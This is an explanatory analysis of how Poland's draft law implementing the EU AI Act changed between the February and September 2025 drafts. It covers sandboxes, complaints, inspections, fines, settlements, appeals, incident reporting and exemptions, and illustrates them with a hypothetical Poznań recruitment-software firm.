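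Under the same article, if another authority takes an active part in supervising the sandbox and gives guidance on its own law, the protection from fines extends to that law. The February and September drafts required only that the AI Commission cooperate with the data protection office on sandboxes. Under the enacted law, the office gives its opinion on the handling of personal data either to the AI Commission or directly to the participants, and the provision refers expressly to the EU rule on fines. In a sandbox, the Poznań firm could therefore be protected from fines under data protection law, a protection that an individual opinion cannot give. It is unclear whether a written opinion alone counts as active supervision, and the law sets no deadline for the office to deliver one.

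Under the final text, a company that has tested a system in a sandbox can also ask for an individual opinion on that system within 90 days of receiving confirmation that it took part. The opinion is free, and the AI Commission has 14 days to answer. This procedure is faster, but the company loses the guarantee of an answer because the AI Commission's silence does not count as agreement if it misses the deadline.

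### Other support

The minister's other tasks in this chapter changed little. They include grants for research and a yearly report on the computing power AI development needs and the energy it is likely to use. The September draft named the IDEAS research institute as one body that could carry out the research programmes. The enacted law also lets the minister pay research institutes under the ministry's supervision to write recommendations on good practice in using AI. Companies can use these recommendations free of charge, but the law does not guarantee that following them will protect anyone from a penalty.

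## Complaints, inspections and fines

Companies can choose when to request an individual opinion or apply for a sandbox, but not when someone complains about them or an inspector contacts them. Suppose the Poznań firm's software now ranks job candidates, and a woman in Łódź believes it rejected her because of her age. Under the bill, she could report the firm but would have no part in the resulting case.

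### Complaints

The February 2025 draft, *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*, allowed any person, company or other organisation to complain to the AI Commission about a breach of the EU AI Act or the Polish act. Complainants did not have to show that the system had affected them, so a trade union could complain about recruitment software before any candidate came forward. The complaint had to name the system, describe the facts, give reasons for suspecting a breach and include an electronic address.

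The chair then had to notify the complainant when the complaint arrived, when the AI Commission opened a case and when the case ended. If the complaint pointed to a possible breach, the chair could ask the AI Commission to open a case but did not have to. The draft set no deadline for this and required no reasons if the chair decided against it, so a complainant might have received only an acknowledgement.

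If the AI Commission opened a case, only the firm would be a party. The complainant would not have a party's rights to see the file, comment on the firm's evidence or appeal. Complainants have stronger rights under the GDPR. If she complained to the data protection office about the same software, she could take the office to court for rejecting her complaint or for not updating her on it for three months.

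In March 2025 the Commissioner for Human Rights, Poland's ombudsman, argued that Article 85 of the EU AI Act requires an effective complaint procedure. The article's wording partly supports this, since it obliges authorities to take complaints into account and handle them under dedicated procedures. A procedure that lets the regulator drop a complaint without explanation hardly meets that standard. But unlike the GDPR, Article 85 gives complainants no right to sue the authority, so it is a weaker basis for making them parties to the case.

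The September draft moved partway towards the ombudsman's position. If a complaint reveals a possible breach, the chair of the AI Commission must ask for proceedings. However, the ministry also removed all three notices to the complainant. The Commission was now more likely to act on a complaint, but the complainant was less likely to hear about it without searching the decisions on the Commission's website. It is hard to see what the ministry gained by removing the notices, since sending three short emails takes little effort.

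Both drafts gave the AI Commission six months to finish a case, counted from the day the firm received the order opening it. Time spent gathering further evidence did not count, so a difficult case could take much longer.

### Inspections

The AI Commission can inspect a company under its own inspection plan, in response to information it receives, or as part of routine monitoring. Under the February draft, an inspection could begin no earlier than seven days after the company received notice. Inspectors would normally work remotely and would need a separate order from the AI Commission to visit the premises. The two main grounds for such an order were the way the system worked and suspected or likely harm to life, health, safety or fundamental rights. The same order could waive the seven days' notice.

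The September draft allowed inspection visits only where there was a risk of harm, and let the AI Commission waive advance notice only for bodies that are not businesses, such as town halls. The draft's explanatory memorandum still describes inspections without notice as possible in exceptional situations and does not mention that companies are exempt from them.

This restriction was probably a mistake. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which covers AI systems, requires authorities to have the power to make unannounced visits. Poland's general law on inspecting businesses, which the bill applies to companies, waives notice when there is a direct threat to life or health. That exception might cover a faulty medical device, but it would not cover age discrimination by recruitment software. A week's notice also gives a company plenty of time to change a program's settings before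 the inspection.

#### Cloud data

Inspectors can demand documents, emails, storage devices and access to computer systems. This includes cloud services that belong to another company, if the inspected company has access to the data and the data concern both that company and the subject of the inspection. IAB Polska objected to the power over cloud data, but the September draft kept it.

The ministry was right to keep inspectors' access to rented servers. Many small software firms own no servers, so without this access an inspector would have little to examine besides laptops. Inspectors can open only what the company itself can open, which gives the cloud provider's other customers reasonable protection.

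#### Who writes the report, and who reads the lawyer's letters

PIIT complained that the inspection procedure was unclear. The February text mistakenly had the inspected company write the draft report on its own inspection (the Polish words for "inspector" and "inspected" differ by only a few letters). The September version corrected this. The company has seven days to object to the draft report, and if it doesn't, it is taken to have accepted the contents.

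The rules on lawyers' communications got worse between the February and September drafts. Both drafts let a company withhold letters to and from its lawyers, and papers it prepared solely to obtain legal protection, if it can prove that they qualify. Under the February draft, an inspector who doubted the claim had to send the document, secured against disclosure, to the competition court in Warsaw, where a judge would decide. The September draft removed the court and did not name a replacement. The memorandum bases the protection on the right to a defence and a fair trial, but a company cannot easily prove that a letter is confidential without showing it to the inspector, who must not read it. The February procedure was slower but much safer for confidential documents.

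The September draft tightened the rules on inspectors' conflicts of interest. The February draft required inspectors to declare within 30 days of being hired whether close relatives worked in areas the AI Commission might inspect. The September draft also required inspectors and outside experts to make a declaration before each inspection.

### From recommendations to orders

If an inspection finds irregularities, the chair issues recommendations and normally gives the company at least 30 days to carry them out. If the company fails to do so, the AI Commission opens proceedings.

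In the February draft, the AI Commission could also open proceedings at once if it suspected a breach, and had to do so if the case involved a prohibited practice or a high-risk system. The September draft required it to open proceedings at once for every possible breach. This largely defeats the purpose of the 30 days, because most irregularities an inspector finds are also possible breaches. A company could be carrying out the recommendations while the AI Commission was already conducting proceedings against it.

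During proceedings the chair can issue a warning that lists the steps the company should take, such as blocking a function or informing users. The company has 14 days to report back. If it ignores the warning, the AI Commission can order it to take the steps, notify other authorities and publish the refusal. The February draft also allowed a fine at this stage, but the September draft left fines to the final decision.

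In urgent cases, the AI Commission can order a company to stop using a system or take it off the market if the system directly endangers life, health, safety or fundamental rights. The February draft also covered systems that could sway public opinion enough to affect the result of an election due within 30 days. The September draft rightly removed this election provision. Fake videos of candidates are a real problem, but the provision did not require the content to be false or the system to break any rule. A regulator whose chair is appointed by parliament should not decide, in the last weeks of a campaign, which systems influence voters too much.

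### Fines

The bill took its maximum fines from the EU AI Act.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover |
| Most other duties | 15 million euros or 3% |
| False or misleading information to authorities | 7.5 million euros or 1% |

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. If the Poznań firm has a turnover of 2 million euros, it risks a fine of at most 60,000 euros for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. If the software also read employees' emotions from video, which the EU generally bans at work, the maximum would be 140,000 euros.

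#### Which breaches the drafts made punishable

The February bill let the AI Commission impose fines in all the cases covered by the EU AI Act's chapter on penalties. In its account of what the bill regulates, however, the explanatory memorandum (*Uzasadnienie*) mentions fines only for breaches of Article 5 of the EU regulation, which lists prohibited practices. Elsewhere, it refers to fines for breaches of the regulation in general. The September bill and its memorandum repeated the mismatch.

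The narrow description in the earlier memorandum probably dated from when the ministry planned to leave most high-risk duties for a later law. A court would start from the text of the statute, so the Poznań firm could not have relied on that memorandum to escape a fine. The memorandum sent to parliament in 2026 refers to the whole regulation, which matches the bill much more closely.

The reference to the whole chapter was slightly too broad, because the chapter also covers fines on developers of general-purpose models, which only the European Commission can impose.

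#### Public bodies

The EU AI Act lets each member state decide to what extent its own public authorities can be fined. Neither the February nor the September draft contained a special rule for them, so a ministry or a town hall would apparently have faced the same maximum fines as a company. Polish data protection law caps fines for most public bodies much lower, at 100,000 zloty.

Polish public offices remained covered by the bill. Its exclusion for public bodies refers to an article of the EU AI Act on authorities of non-EU countries and international organisations that use AI in police or judicial cooperation with the EU. The September memorandum confusingly describes a much broader exclusion, for public bodies "covered by other legal provisions".

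Treating companies and ministries equally is right in principle, since a job applicant suffers the same harm whichever one rejects her unfairly. But once the September draft sent all fines to the state budget, fining a ministry would mostly move money within that budget. An order to stop using the AI system would be more effective.

#### Negotiated reductions

Both drafts allowed a company to negotiate a smaller fine. To qualify, it had to end the breach and tell the AI Commission everything relevant, including who else took part. The Commission then wrote a settlement, which the company could accept only as a whole and by giving up its right to appeal. If the talks failed, the Commission could not use any of the company's statements that contained information new to it.

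The discount on a fine is between 20% and 70%. A company that reports its own breach before a case begins can get between 30% and 90%, so a fine of 15 million euros could fall to 1.5 million. In exceptional cases the AI Commission can waive the penalty. The September draft cited the wrong article for the higher discount, the one on publishing decisions.

A company cannot settle if its conduct led to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but it can settle after violating fundamental rights. The Poznań firm could therefore settle an age discrimination case without anyone consulting the woman in Łódź. The firm may promise her compensation as part of the settlement, but it does not have to.

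Rewarding companies that come forward makes sense for a small regulator, which will never find most breaches by itself. But a 90% discount is very generous, and the September draft made it safer to break the agreement.

| Matter | February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company breaks a settlement | Fine of up to 10 million zloty; case reopens | Case reopens |
| Board member responsible for this | Fine of up to 1 million zloty | No separate fine |
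| Obstructing an inspection | Fine, restriction of liberty or up to two years in prison | Fine or restriction of liberty |
| Who receives the fines | The AI Commission's office | The state budget |
| Time to pay once the decision is final | 14 days | 30 days |

When a case reopens, the company risks the full fine, minus what it has already paid, so it may gain only time from the settlement. Changing who receives the money was an improvement, because a regulator that keeps the fines has a financial reason to impose them.

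The AI Commission could also reduce a fine if the company complied with an earlier warning within three months of receiving the decision to fine it, unless the breach had caused death or serious injury. The drafts set no limit on this reduction and required no confession. A company confident of getting the reduction could therefore ignore the warning until it was fined.

### Appeals

A fined company has one month to appeal to the competition and consumer protection court. This court is a division of the Regional Court in Warsaw and also reviews decisions of the consumer office and the communications regulator. The appeal goes through the AI Commission, which can accept the company's arguments and change its decision. The September draft gave it 14 days to do so. Orders made during the proceedings, such as warnings, can be appealed within one week.

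The court can dismiss the appeal, cancel the decision or replace it with its own. This is a fuller review than companies get in the administrative courts, which mainly check whether an authority acted lawfully. Challenges to the data protection office's decisions go to the administrative courts, so if the Poznań software broke both the EU AI Act and the GDPR, two different courts could assess the same facts.

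An appeal suspends payment of the fine but not necessarily an order to withdraw the software, because the AI Commission can make such an order enforceable immediately. The February draft's provision for appeals against these urgent orders cited the wrong paragraphs. The September version corrected the mistake, which was probably harmless because the February draft also gave the court general jurisdiction over the AI Commission's decisions.

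The AI Commission publishes its decisions even if they are appealed, and notes whether each one is final. It also keeps a public list of the systems for which it has imposed fines. For a small software company, losing customers because of this publicity could cost more than the fine. The woman in Łódź could read the published decision, but she could not appeal if she thought the fine too low.

### Serious incidents

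The ministry's February draft required providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 24 hours of discovering it. The EU AI Act allows them up to 15 days in ordinary cases, ten days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the EU deadlines apply directly, a company that reported an ordinary case on the third day would have had a strong defence.

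The September draft replaced the 24-hour deadline with a reference to the EU deadlines and postponed the whole chapter until 2 August 2026. It also extended the duty to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as an employer that buys the Poznań software. According to the memorandum, the ministry kept this subject in the bill, while leaving most high-risk rules for later, because quick reactions limit the damage and support public trust.

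The new wording in the September draft required reports of an "incident creating a serious risk", which the bill did not define. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that has led to certain kinds of harm. A hospital whose diagnostic system nearly caused a wrong operation would not have to report it under the EU definition, but might under the Polish one. Reports of near misses can be very useful, as aviation has shown, but if the ministry wanted them, it should have asked for them clearly.

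The September draft improved the sharing of incident reports. Under the February draft, the chair shared them with other authorities only on request. The September draft required the chair to send them unprompted to the European Commission and the national cybersecurity teams, and also to the bodies that protect fundamental rights if the incident concerned those rights. The data protection office could receive them either way.

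### Exemptions

Both drafts exempted national defence, the intelligence and counterintelligence services, and research, but not the police, the border guard or the anti-corruption bureau.

The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The February draft instead exempted the statutory tasks of particular agencies. This difference matters most for the Internal Security Agency (ABW), which also investigates crimes. The exemption expressly covered locating, pursuing and identifying suspects and convicted people where this concerned internal security. Polish law cannot release the agency from the EU's bans, for instance on certain uses of live facial recognition, but the exemption could mean that nobody in Poland has the power to enforce them.

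The September draft narrowed this gap considerably. It would exempt the tasks of the agency and the foreign intelligence service only if they fell outside the areas the EU AI Act treats as high-risk, which include biometrics, law enforcement and border control. The two military services kept a full exemption, but without the passage about pursuing suspects. The memorandum justifies the exemptions by the need for special procedures in security matters but does not mention the new limit, the most important change in this part of the bill.

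Under the February draft, the exempt services could still request personal data and other information that the AI Commission had collected, if they needed it for their statutory tasks.

The research exemption hardly changed. It covers basic and applied research and development work, but not tests in real conditions or products on the market. A university that helps the Poznań firm develop its ranking method on invented CVs is exempt, but the AI Commission can inspect them once they test the method on real job applicants.
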